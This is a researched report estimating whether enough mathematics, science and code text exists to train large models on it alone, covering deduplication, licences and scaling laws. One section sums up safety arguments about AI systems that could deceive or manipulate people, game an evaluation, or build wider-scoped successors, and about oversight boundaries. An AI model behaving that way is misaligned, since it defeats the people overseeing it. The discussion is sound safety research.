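# Are there enough mathematics, science and code texts to train large AI models on them alone?

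## Tokens, training compute and models limited to mathematics, science and code

Developers train a large language model by collecting an enormous number of documents, many from the web, and adjusting the model until it is good at predicting what text comes next. Recent models with downloadable weights are trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens (units of text about the size of a short word), according to *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026). Microsoft AI (2026) trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens from web pages, public code, books, academic papers, news and other human writing.

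Some researchers in AI safety have suggested a much narrower training set of mathematics, science and code, without general human text. Such a set is a *restricted corpus*. Finding out whether enough technical writing exists to train a large model is mostly a matter of counting, but two valid counts of the same source can differ by a factor of ten or more because they measure different things.

### How training uses text

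Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, pieces from a fixed list that are usually words or parts of words. A common word such as "the" becomes one token, while a rare word or a long variable name becomes several. The model consists largely of adjustable numbers called *parameters*, and its size is usually measured by the number of parameters, N. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable.

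*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at one quarter the loss would be 1.39. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 3.42 for a small model with 257 million parameters, trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens of web text. That corresponds to giving each correct token a probability of about 1 in 31.

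When a model trains on the same text more than once, its counts of unique tokens and training tokens differ. *Unique tokens*, U, are the tokens left after developers remove duplicate text, each counted once. *Training tokens*, D, are all the tokens the model sees, including repeats. An *epoch* is one full pass through the unique tokens, so D equals U times the number of epochs.

*Training compute*, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For standard models it is approximately

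C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and about four are used to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

If the restricted corpus holds only 5 billion unique tokens, the developers can still reach 20 billion training tokens by running four epochs. Training still takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, because U does not appear in the formula. However, the model generally learns less from a repeated token than from a fresh one. The resulting increase in loss over training on 20 billion fresh tokens is the *excess loss*.

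The developers could have spent the same compute on a larger model and fewer tokens, or the reverse. The split that gives the lowest loss is called *compute-optimal*. For ordinary prose, the best-known rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, as in the example. Xu and colleagues start from the observation that training compute is growing faster than the supply of natural-language data, so even general-purpose models may run short of text. A model limited to mathematics, science and code would reach that limit sooner because it has less text to draw on.

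### From terabytes to unique tokens

Builders of code datasets often quote sizes in terabytes. These sizes don't convert directly into tokens, partly because the amount of text in a token varies. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) compares how the tokenizers of 80 models split different kinds of writing. The middle column below gives the median number of bytes per token, and the right-hand column gives the corresponding number of tokens in one terabyte of text.

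| Kind of text | Bytes per token | Tokens in one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| C++ code | 3.36 | 298 billion |
| Mathematics papers | 3.58 | 280 billion |
| Python code | 3.69 | 271 billion |
| Physics papers | 4.26 | 235 billion |
| News | 4.60 | 217 billion |
| Computer science papers | 4.78 | 209 billion |

Tokenizers split code and formulas into smaller pieces than prose, presumably because brackets, symbols and indentation take up tokens. Python averages about 3.0 to 4.0 bytes per token depending on the tokenizer, so the same terabyte can yield from 247 billion to 337 billion tokens. This is one reason to restate the rule of thumb in bytes, as *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) does with its figure of about 60 bytes of English per parameter.

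Cleaning affects the token count much more than these differences do. In 2026 the company Hugging Face, which hosts open datasets and models, released The Stack v3, a copy of the public code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The raw version is 113.7 terabytes, or about 34 trillion tokens at 3.3 bytes per token, which is more than Microsoft AI used for its whole model. The version meant for training is 15.9 terabytes, or roughly 4.9 trillion tokens, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. File size on disk can also understate the amount of code. The official page for the raw corpus, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, lists 53 terabytes of storage for more than 110 terabytes of code, probably because the stored files are compressed.

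Part of the reduction comes from deduplication. The simplest form, exact deduplication, computes a short fingerprint of each file and keeps one file per fingerprint. It misses copies that differ by even one character, which *near-deduplication* also catches. For The Stack v3, Hugging Face broke every file into overlapping runs of five tokens and, for pairs of files, estimated the share of all their distinct runs that appeared in both. It put pairs that reached 70% into the same cluster and kept one file from each cluster for the training version.

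Exact deduplication and near-deduplication differ most on the history of a software project. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) gives the example of a file that programmers have edited 30 times, with each version about 95% identical to the one before. No two versions match exactly, so exact deduplication keeps all 30. In a random sample of 306 public projects, Chopra found that the full history of a typical project held the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code. For mature projects the figure was 89. Near-deduplication reduced the repetition to about two copies. A team that trained on every version of every file could therefore report 19 times as many tokens as the current code contains, but have only about twice as much text after near-deduplication.

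How much text counts as unique therefore depends partly on the similarity threshold. Chopra notes that the developers of SantaCoder, an earlier code model, removed a further 16 to 20% of files when they compared longer runs of tokens and lowered the threshold from 85% to 70%. General text has the same problem on a larger scale, because many datasets come from the same web crawls. Held's team pooled 152 open datasets totalling 25.25 trillion tokens, and deduplication across the whole pool removed 2.13 trillion.

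Near-deduplication cut The Stack v3 from 113.7 to 99.3 terabytes, which was the smaller part of the total loss. Quality filters and size limits account for most of the rest. The filters drop files in which fewer than a quarter of the characters are letters, files with extremely long lines, files marked as automatically generated, and files with large blocks of encoded data. Much of this material, such as tables of numbers, machine output and images written out as characters, is text only in the sense that a computer stores it as text.

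Developers can filter much more strictly than that. *UltraData-Code* (2026) starts from the training version of The Stack v3 and selects files for their role in a project and their algorithmic content. This keeps 25% of the Python files, 13% of the JavaScript and 8% of the PHP. About 245 billion tokens remain across the 11 languages it covers, a twentieth of the 4.9 trillion, though that larger total spans 713 languages. Held's team instead sorted documents into five quality bands, on the view that relatively poor text is still useful in some proportion. A figure for U is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which filter produced it.

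### Why leave people out of the training text

The case for restricted training is about safety. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that researchers should pay more attention to AI systems that work without modelling humans. To deceive or manipulate people, a system needs some grasp of what they believe and how they react. A system that has learned a lot of physics but very little about people is further from being able to do this.

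*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the same worry on a larger scale, that an AI system with sufficiently detailed models of human thinking could manipulate a whole society. It also argues that an independent institution could test a new AI system by using precise human models to simulate how people would fare with it. But if developers have the same models, they can tune their system to pass, like a student who has seen the exam questions in advance.

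Garrabrant has since put more weight on oversight. Honest and manipulative reasoning about a person may be very hard to tell apart, even for someone who can inspect the system's internals. It should be easier to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, so forbidding all reasoning about people gives the overseer a much clearer boundary to monitor.

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a training proposal called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use tools for inspecting its internal workings to check that its reasoning stays within those subjects. Hubinger did not think the restriction was sufficient by itself, because a model limited to technical problems could still build another model with a wider scope.

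He acknowledged that confining an advanced system to technical problems could massively limit its usefulness, though he thought advances in areas such as protein folding might bring economic gains large enough to compensate. Whether such a model could compete at all would depend on how hard technical problems are for machine learning compared with other domains, which he left open. The model would also help little with research on making other AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people and what they want. He did not estimate how much technical material the training would take.

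Garrabrant has pointed to another drawback, which affects safety as well as capability. Human writing is full of worked examples of reasoning. A system that cannot learn from them has to go through a long search, something like evolution, to discover how to reason, and it may end up reasoning in ways people find hard to follow.

Hubinger wrote about abstract problems, which a computer could in principle generate and mark without any human author, whereas people wrote the papers, textbooks and programs considered here. These texts supply worked examples, which should reduce the disadvantage that Garrabrant describes, but they also bring back some of what the proposal meant to keep out. In their papers, researchers thank colleagues, answer rivals and anticipate referees' objections. Programmers use comments in code to warn the next programmer, apologise for a shortcut or complain about a customer.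 Some newer code comes from AI models, but using it hardly avoids the problem, because those models mostly learned from general human text.

### Restriction by subject, by licence and by mention of people

Three different rules for deciding what stays in the corpus are easy to confuse, and each leaves a different number of tokens.

Restricting training data by subject keeps mathematics, science and code, regardless of who owns them. Most of the difficulty is in classifying borderline texts. Psychology, economics and epidemiology are sciences, but they study people. GitHub holds personal portfolio pages and music surveys as well as sorting algorithms, and a filter that works by file type will keep them all.

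A restriction by licence keeps text that the owner allows others to reuse, whatever its subject. A *permissive licence*, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows reuse with few conditions. The Stack v3 excludes files for which its tools detected a non-permissive licence, but it keeps files with no detected licence. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* points out that these files grant the public no right of reuse. The open-text project behind Common Pile's *Stack V2* applied a stricter rule to the previous version of The Stack, keeping only openly licensed repositories. If a repository had several licences, all of them had to be on an approved list. A looser standard leaves plenty of general text. Held's 25.25 trillion tokens come entirely from datasets whose creators license them broadly or explicitly permit training, although a licence on a collection does not settle the rights in each document in it.

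The remaining rule, to exclude text that describes people, is the closest to the safety argument and the hardest to apply. Hugging Face replaces names, email addresses and passwords in the training version of The Stack v3 with placeholders, but it does this for privacy. It leaves in programs that model human behaviour, such as one that predicts which customers will cancel a subscription. Dropping every document that mentions a person would remove most papers, because they list their authors. A more precise method is to filter individual tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies this as a way to weaken chosen capabilities, such as those useful for disinformation or biological weapons, while sparing others. It finds that, given enough training compute, the filtering can work even when some of the labels marking what to remove are wrong. Token filtering might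 remove the acknowledgements from a physics paper and keep the physics, but it would not remove the traces an author leaves in the order of an argument or the choice of an example.

The rules overlap only in part. A physics paper under a publisher's full copyright meets the subject rule but not the licence rule. A dating app under the MIT licence meets both, but its code is about people throughout. Applying all three rules gives the smallest corpus and the one most faithful to the original proposals. Most published counts of technical text reflect the first rule, the second, or a mixture of the two.

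Each rule leaves some number of unique tokens, U. To use a training compute budget, C, efficiently, developers need some number of training tokens, D. Is U at least as large as D, and if so, up to what value of C?

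## Five views on whether these corpora are large enough

Researchers who work on training data disagree about how serious the shortage of text is, and they hold roughly five views. Most were trying to improve general-purpose or coding models and weren't considering training on only mathematics, science and code, so applying their arguments here sometimes means extending them. Someone can hold more than one of these views, for example that technical text is scarce and that repeating it during training makes up for most of the scarcity.

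### Compute grows faster than text

The pessimistic view is that demand for training text will far outgrow supply. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining, the main stage of training, grows fourfold. If the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed, model size and training tokens grow together, and compute grows with the square of either, so four times the compute requires twice the tokens. After five years, developers would want 32 times as many tokens as today, but the supply of web text would be only 1.16 times as large.

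Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, argue that limited data constrains training more in mathematics and code, where datasets are often orders of magnitude smaller than the available compute could use. They see signs of scarcity in developers already filtering the web aggressively, showing the model the best parts more often, and adding a late stage of training on small specialised collections.

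Training on code may also use up tokens faster than training on prose. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that code needs far more training tokens per parameter than prose, about 150 instead of 20 at the largest budget they tested. Their explanation is that programs repeat the same syntax and standard patterns, so a model learns these early and then has to read much more code before it meets anything new.

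They use the same finding to explain why most prominent code models have 32 billion parameters or fewer. Loss kept falling as the models in their experiments grew, so they attribute the small sizes to a shortage of good code and the need for fast responses. They also found that adding some ordinary prose helped when code was limited but did harm at larger budgets. A developer who trains only on mathematics, science and code can't add such prose.

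The best-known forecast for text in general comes from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI. In 2024 they estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, allowing for repeated use, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Mathematics and science make up only a fraction of that stock.

However, the same group had predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It raised its estimate of the stock about fivefold after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and papers. It raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five because of evidence that models can benefit from training on the same text several times. Both corrections support more optimistic views of the supply of technical text.

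### Published datasets undercount what exists

The size of a dataset depends on what its builders managed to collect and what they chose to keep, and for code both have changed quickly. According to Hugging Face, the raw collection grew by a factor of 1.7 between the second and third versions of The Stack, but the training version grew eightfold in bytes. Most of that eightfold growth comes from keeping a larger share of what the crawl collected, and only a small part comes from new code. Deduplication had removed more than half of the second version, and *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that a bug made it discard more files than intended.

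Even the full third version leaves out a lot of material. Its index lists 43.9 billion files, but Hugging Face did not include the contents of 28.3 billion of them because they were binary, too large or of a type its software could not identify. The crawl also skipped project histories and most of the unpopular copies of projects. The index records where each missing file is, so other teams can fetch it and apply their own filters. Much of the missing material would be useless as training text, but it includes PDF documents and programs in obscure languages.

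Mathematical datasets have grown in a similar way. A comparison in *MegaMath* (2025) lists a web collection from October 2023 with 14.5 billion tokens. MegaMath's own web collection, from April 2025, has 263.9 billion. It is 18 times as large because its builders found and kept more mathematics, not because people wrote that much more in 18 months. In science, *Data Darwinism* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the literature as largely untapped by open training datasets. Papers and books are hard to acquire, and many exist only as scanned pages that software has to turn into text.

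Hugging Face does not say that the code it found is enough for any particular model. Better collection also gives mostly a one-off gain. With tokens per parameter fixed, a corpus eight times larger supports 64 times as much compute, which is three years of growth if compute quadruples each year. Some of the additional text may also be of poor quality. MegaMath's smaller "Pro" version of its web data holds 15.1 billion tokens, about the size of the 2023 collection.

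### One pass leaves much of the text unlearned

Developers have usually trained large models on each document only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, argue that this wastes text. In their experiments, training for up to four epochs on the same text gave almost the same loss as training on an equal number of fresh tokens. Training larger models for more epochs extracted still more from the text, but the compute required rose rapidly. On this view, a developer who runs out of new text should first check how much the model has learned from the text already used.

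Kim and colleagues start from the same growth rates as the pessimists but draw a more hopeful conclusion. If compute grows fourfold a year and text hardly grows, compute becomes plentiful relative to text. They therefore ask how good a model a fixed amount of text can produce when compute is unlimited. In that case, methods that seem to use too much compute today become worth using. One is much stronger *weight decay*, which keeps the parameters small and makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. Another is an *ensemble*, a set of separately trained models whose predictions the developer averages. They estimate that standard methods would need about five times as much text to match the two combined.

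They also tried ensembles and repetition on mathematical web pages, and got better results with 4 billion tokens than with 73 billion tokens and ordinary training. But those models had already been through general pretraining, so the result is weaker evidence about a model trained only on mathematics.

Reusing text could also ease the problem of quality. According to *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), training for up to ten epochs on a strictly filtered dataset can work better than training for one epoch on the dataset it was drawn from, which is ten times larger, if developers adjust the training method. If the same holds for technical text, developers could filter out most of the poor material and lose little.

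The main disagreement is about how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. With enough passes a model *overfits*, meaning that it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. In the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, the value of another pass can fall to zero but never below it. Lovelace and colleagues found that further passes can increase the loss on unseen text, and that this happens sooner for larger models. Beyond a certain compute budget, they recommend training a larger model with fewer passes.

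The two groups agree more than their formulas suggest. Muennighoff and colleagues also saw loss rise in some runs, but they left most of those runs out when fitting their formula and expected suitable regularization to prevent the problem. Lovelace and colleagues then found that strong weight decay, a form of regularization, reduced their measure of overfitting by about 70%. Both groups worked mainly with general web text. Code is already very repetitive, and it may tolerate repeated training better or worse than web text does.

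### Models can write the missing text

Qin and colleagues argue that raw scientific text is hard for a model to learn from because experts skip steps that other experts can fill in. In their experiments, raw text brought almost no benefit. They therefore used language models to clean the text, write out the missing reasoning, explain technical terms and add analogies. Most of the improvement came from the added explanation. If they are right, a count of published tokens understates what a model could learn from the scientific literature. They also expect the process to repeat, with better models preparing better data for later ones.

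MegaMath includes 64.5 billion tokens of synthetic data, in the form of code, questions with answers, and text interleaved with code. Mathematics and code are especially suited to synthetic data because a computer can check much of the output. It can run a program against tests, or check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A developer can generate thousands of attempts, discard the failures and train on the rest. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow domains such as mathematics and coding. That is a serious limitation for someone developing a general chatbot, but it matters much less to someone who wants a model only for those domains.

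Text can be correct and still be of little use for training. A proof checker will accept a million variations on the same simple sum, none of which teaches a model anything new. The experimental sciences have no equivalent check, so a model that expands a chemistry paper can insert a plausible but false step without anyone noticing.

Rewritten text, like AI-written code, comes from models that learned mostly from general human text, which is a drawback for a restricted corpus. Qin and colleagues got better results with a stronger rewriting model, which makes it harder to avoid depending on such models.

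### A useful specialist can be small

The remaining view is that these corpora should not be judged against the largest training budgets. Its clearest advocate is JetBrains, which makes software for programmers. JetBrains' *Small Models, Big Impact* (2025) reports a talk by Kris Kang, the company's head of product for AI, in favour of what the company calls "focal models". These usually have fewer than 10 billion parameters and serve a single field, such as code, law or medicine.

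A company running a product cares more about having a model that does the job quickly and cheaply enough than about getting the lowest loss from its training budget. It pays for training once but pays to run the model on every request, and larger models cost more per request. If the job is narrow, users also hardly notice improvements beyond a certain model size. The developer can stop there, and its need for text then stops growing too, however much compute the leading laboratories go on to use.

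Code completion, in which a model suggests the next lines as a programmer types, fits this argument well. In *Mellum*, Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025) describe a JetBrains model that had to answer 90% of requests within half a second. They chose a size of 4 billion parameters, and pretraining took about two weeks on 256 processors. Hundreds of thousands of programmers use the company's Mellum models. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size needs 80 billion training tokens, fewer than even the first version of The Stack contained.

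JetBrains trained the model on about 4 trillion tokens, fifty times as many as the rule of thumb for prose recommends for a model of its size. Developers often train small models far past the compute-optimal point, because the extra training improves the model without making it slower or more expensive to run. Under the same rule, the compute JetBrains used would have trained a model of about 28 billion parameters on about 570 billion tokens, so choosing the smaller model raised the number of training tokens sevenfold. JetBrains reached 4 trillion by sampling its datasets several times, so its case for small models depends partly on the value of repetition. The training data also included Wikipedia, to help the model with comments and other ordinary language in programs.

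*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) provides more direct evidence on specialised training. The researchers trained models from scratch only on questions and answers in mathematics or programming. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 51% on a set of competitive programming problems, and one with 7 billion scored 43% on a difficult mathematics competition. Models with ordinary pretraining scored 8 to 20 percentage points higher. Hassid and colleagues take the specialised models' high scores as a sign that this kind of training fits models closely to particular tests. The scores may therefore be weak evidence of how a specialised model would handle unfamiliar work.

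JetBrains has a commercial interest in small models, and its cost figures are unreliable. It assumes that a company with 1,000 employees would spend $15,000 a day on a frontier model, which comes to about $5,500 per employee a year, but then gives the annual figure as $45,000. Still, larger models generally cost more to run.

Hubinger hoped that a model confined to technical subjects would produce advances in areas such as protein folding. A more important limitation is that a good code-completion tool is weak evidence that a small model could do that. JetBrains' *Mellum2 Goes Open Source* (2026) announces a successor meant to handle frequent, repetitive steps alongside frontier models, and says, "Not every task requires the largest model." The successor has 12 billion parameters and uses 2.5 billion of them for any one token. Its developers trained it on natural language as well as code.

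### The quantities in dispute

Most of these disagreements concern the terms of one equation. Write k for the number of training tokens per parameter that compute-optimal training requires. Model size is then D/k, and substituting this into C ≈ 6 × N × D gives

C ≈ 6 × D² / k.

This is the largest compute-optimal budget that D training tokens can support, if each token is as useful as a fresh one. Because D is squared, doubling the supply of useful tokens quadruples the budget, while doubling k only halves it.

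The value of k is disputed. If Luo and colleagues are right that code needs about 150 tokens per parameter, a given amount of code supports less than a seventh of the budget that the rule for prose suggests.

Estimates of the number of unique tokens differ partly because nobody has collected all the text, and partly because researchers disagree about which text is good enough to keep.

Repeated tokens may help a model nearly as much as new ones in the early epochs and harm it later. When they become harmful depends on the model's size and the training method, so no single ratio can be used to convert repeated tokens into an equivalent amount of new text.

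Generated tokens vary even more in value. A model could learn more from a clear explanation of a difficult paper than from the paper itself, but it might learn nothing from another routine exercise.

How much training text a specialised model needs depends on what people want it to do. The same corpus could be large enough for a model that completes lines of code and much too small for one meant to make discoveries in biology.

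## How many tokens compute-optimal training needs, for prose and for code

The formula at the end of the last section, C ≈ 6 × D² / k, depends on k, the number of training tokens per parameter that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. For prose the usual value is about 20, and checks have supported it fairly well. The value of about 150 for code is much less certain, and studies disagree on whether k for code rises or falls as compute grows.

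### The Chinchilla law

Until 2022, developers used most of their additional compute to train larger models. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

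To check this advice, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that model size and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan's team had reached a different answer partly because it used the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly each step changes the parameters, for every run. This made short runs look worse than they could have been.

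The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, which has four times as many parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues described the losses of their models with a formula now known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

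E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text. It is above zero because no amount of reading makes every next word predictable. The second term is the loss due to limited size, because even a perfectly trained model with N parameters can't capture every pattern in the text. The third is the loss due to limited training, because the model has seen only D tokens. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the results of real training runs.

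*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrects the constants to E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these values, the formula puts Chinchilla's own loss at about 1.97. Of this, 1.82 is irreducible, about 0.08 comes from limited size and about 0.08 from limited training. More parameters and more text can therefore remove only a small part of the loss, and k is chosen to remove it with the least compute.

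### Finding the best split

A fixed compute budget fixes the product of model size and training tokens, since N × D = C/6. A developer who makes the model 1% larger must train on about 1% fewer tokens. The larger model reduces the second term of the law by about α percent, and the missing tokens raise the third term by about β percent. At the best split the gain and the cost are equal:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

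Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

Dividing D by N gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

k = (1/G²) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent on C is zero and k is the same at every budget. If α is larger, the loss due to limited model size shrinks faster as models grow, so limited text becomes the main problem and k rises with compute. If β is larger, k falls. Small differences between α and β greatly change the k that researchers predict when they extrapolate from low-compute experiments to very large budgets.

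When k is constant, solving C ≈ 6D²/k for the number of tokens gives

D = √(kC/6).

Ten times the compute then requires only about 3.2 times as many tokens. Raising k from 20 to 150, a factor of 7.5, multiplies the number of tokens by 2.7.

### How firm the figure of 20 is

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the optimum in three ways. First, they tracked which model size had the lowest loss at each point in training. Second, they trained models of different sizes with the same compute, fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point. Third, they fitted the law above to all the results. The first two methods gave about 21 and 27 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters, but the fitted law gave 94 trillion.

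To find out why, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the law. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla with 20. The new fit implied about 20, in agreement with the other two methods. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The team had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which was enough to make the predictions inaccurate.

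In the corrected law, α and β are nearly equal, so k changes little, from about 22 at 10²¹ FLOP to about 16 at 10²⁶. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites this replication and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), which found that the result holds under sizable perturbations.

Newer experiments with other data give a wider range. At 10²⁰ FLOP, *Compute Optimal Tokenization* finds an optimum of about 60 bytes of English per parameter, which is only 13 tokens with a standard tokenizer. This leaves out the parameters that convert tokens to and from numbers. Counting them, as Hoffmann does, would lower the ratio slightly.

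In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) argue that the Chinchilla law uses the wrong formula. It treats the loss from limited model size and the loss from limited text as independent, but a larger model benefits more from additional text. The paper's formula raises the sum of the two terms to a power, which lets size and text interact. This predicts loss much better for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. Videau and colleagues also estimated the best ratio of text to model size directly from the measured losses, without assuming any formula.

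For this they used Farseer, a public set of more than 400 training runs on prose. In both of their direct estimates, k falls as compute grows. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more compute than any of the runs used, they expect 20 to 40 tokens per parameter. The ordinary Chinchilla law, fitted to the same runs, gives about 380, which would raise the number of training tokens from roughly 10 trillion to 36 trillion.

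*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) assumes that both exponents are one third, which makes k constant, and finds that the best model sizes in the Farseer runs are consistent with this. The Farseer team had concluded that k rises. Researchers have thus interpreted the same experiments as showing a rising, a constant and a falling ratio.

For prose at large budgets, 20 tokens per parameter is still a reasonable central estimate, and the better-supported alternatives are within about a factor of two of it. Because the number of tokens, D, scales with the square root of k, changing k by a factor of two changes D by only about 40%.

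### Demand at large budgets

The table shows how many training tokens and what model size the formula gives at 20 and 150 tokens per parameter. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, somewhat less than the smallest budget shown.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens at k = 20 | Parameters at k = 20 | Tokens at k = 150 | Parameters at k = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.8 trillion | 91 billion | 5 trillion | 33 billion |
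| 10²⁵ | 5.8 trillion | 289 billion | 16 trillion | 105 billion |
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 913 billion | 50 trillion | 333 billion |

These token counts assume that no text is repeated, because Hoffmann's team trained its models on less than one full pass through the corpus in the runs behind the law. At 150 tokens per parameter, a compute budget of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about all 4.9 trillion tokens in the training version of The Stack v3.

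A developer with too little text can make up for some of the missing tokens by training a larger model. With Besiroglu's constants, a model trained on half the optimal number of tokens needs 2.5 times as many parameters as the compute-optimal model to reach the same loss, and training it takes about 26% more compute. With a quarter of the tokens, it needs 17 times as many parameters and 4.3 times as much compute. Below about 14% of the optimal number, no model is large enough to reach that loss.

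The numbers in the table are therefore more flexible than they look. A developer with half the listed amount of text can make up for the shortage with fairly little extra compute, but larger shortages require steeply increasing amounts. The exact amount is uncertain because Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla law is least accurate for models trained on very little text for their size.

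### The experiments behind the figure for code

The figure of 150 comes from Luo and colleagues, who trained 117 models, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, on 2 to 128 billion tokens of code alone. The code came from public GitHub repositories and had already been deduplicated and filtered. They reduced the share of some very common languages, keeping 5% of the HTML and half of the Java, which left 896 billion tokens. They measured loss on 6.3 million tokens of production code from a private company codebase that did not overlap with the training data.

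The Chinchilla law fitted to these runs is

L = 0.219 + 534/N^0.485 + 76.1/D^0.298.

They also fitted the Farseer project's more flexible formula, in which the effect of additional text depends on model size. It matched the 117 runs slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% instead of 1.03%.

The team then tested the formulas by training three models at a larger budget of 5.36 × 10²¹ FLOP, each with a different split between model size and amount of text. All three were outside the range of the original experiments in size or in training tokens.

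| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

The model with 150 tokens per parameter did best, as the Farseer formula had predicted. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured loss in all three cases, while the Chinchilla law's were off by 1.7% to 3.5%. The test is good evidence that the best ratio for this code is well above 20 tokens per parameter.

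It is weaker evidence for 150 in particular, because with only three ratios the true optimum could be anywhere in a wide range. A parabola through the three losses, like those Hoffmann and colleagues used, is lowest at about 80 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla law fitted to the 117 runs gives an optimum of about 200.

The Farseer formula's errors also suggest a figure below 150. The formula predicted that the model with 424 tokens per parameter would beat the one with 20, but the one with 20 did better. It had overestimated the performance of the small model trained on a lot of text and underestimated that of the larger model trained on less.

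Part of the gap between 20 and 150 tokens per parameter may come from the experimental set-up rather than the code. Luo's team followed the Farseer project's procedures for designing its models. Followed back to 5.36 × 10²¹ FLOP, Videau's falling curves for the Farseer prose runs give very roughly 50 to 140 tokens per parameter. Luo's team compared code and prose with the same formula and still found a higher ratio for code at every budget it studied, but the difference may be much smaller than the comparison with Chinchilla suggests.

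Differences in how researchers count parameters also play a small part. Luo's team left out the table that turns tokens into numbers, while Hoffmann's team included it. If the table is counted, the best of the three test models has about 132 tokens per parameter.

The ratio of tokens to parameters had little effect on the loss, which may be the most useful result for a developer who is short of code. Training at 20 tokens per parameter used 127 billion tokens instead of the 341 billion used at 150, and the loss was only 1.2% higher. By the Chinchilla law fitted to code, training at the best ratio would reach that higher loss with just under two thirds of the compute, but would need about 300 billion tokens. A developer could therefore train on less than half as much code by using about one and a half times the compute.

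### Why code might need more text, and more still at larger budgets

Luo and colleagues attribute the high ratio to the repetitiveness of code. If most code is routine, adding more of it is an inefficient way to improve a model, so they recommend training on complex code more often. Making the model larger helped more with code than with prose, although they had suspected that the benefits would level off early because most prominent code models are small. They suggest that a larger model is better at learning how simple constructs combine into complex algorithms.

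In their fitted law α is 0.485 and β is 0.298, so enlarging the model reduces the loss due to limited size faster than adding text reduces the loss due to limited text. The best ratio therefore rises with compute. The law gives about 77 tokens per parameter at 10²⁰ FLOP and 200 at the test budget. At 10²⁴ FLOP it gives about 690, which would require 11 trillion tokens of code instead of the 5 trillion in the table above. At 10²⁶ FLOP it gives about 2,100 tokens per parameter, or 186 trillion tokens in total. Under the Farseer formula, the ratio rises even faster.

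If the trend continued that far, a shortage of code would be certain at large budgets. However, 10²⁶ FLOP is nearly 19,000 times the largest budget the team tested. The Farseer runs on prose show how unreliable such an extrapolation can be, because their rising trend disappeared when Videau's team made a direct estimate instead of using the usual formulas. Nobody seems to have made the same estimate with Luo's runs on code, although it would take fairly few resources and would show whether the rise is real.

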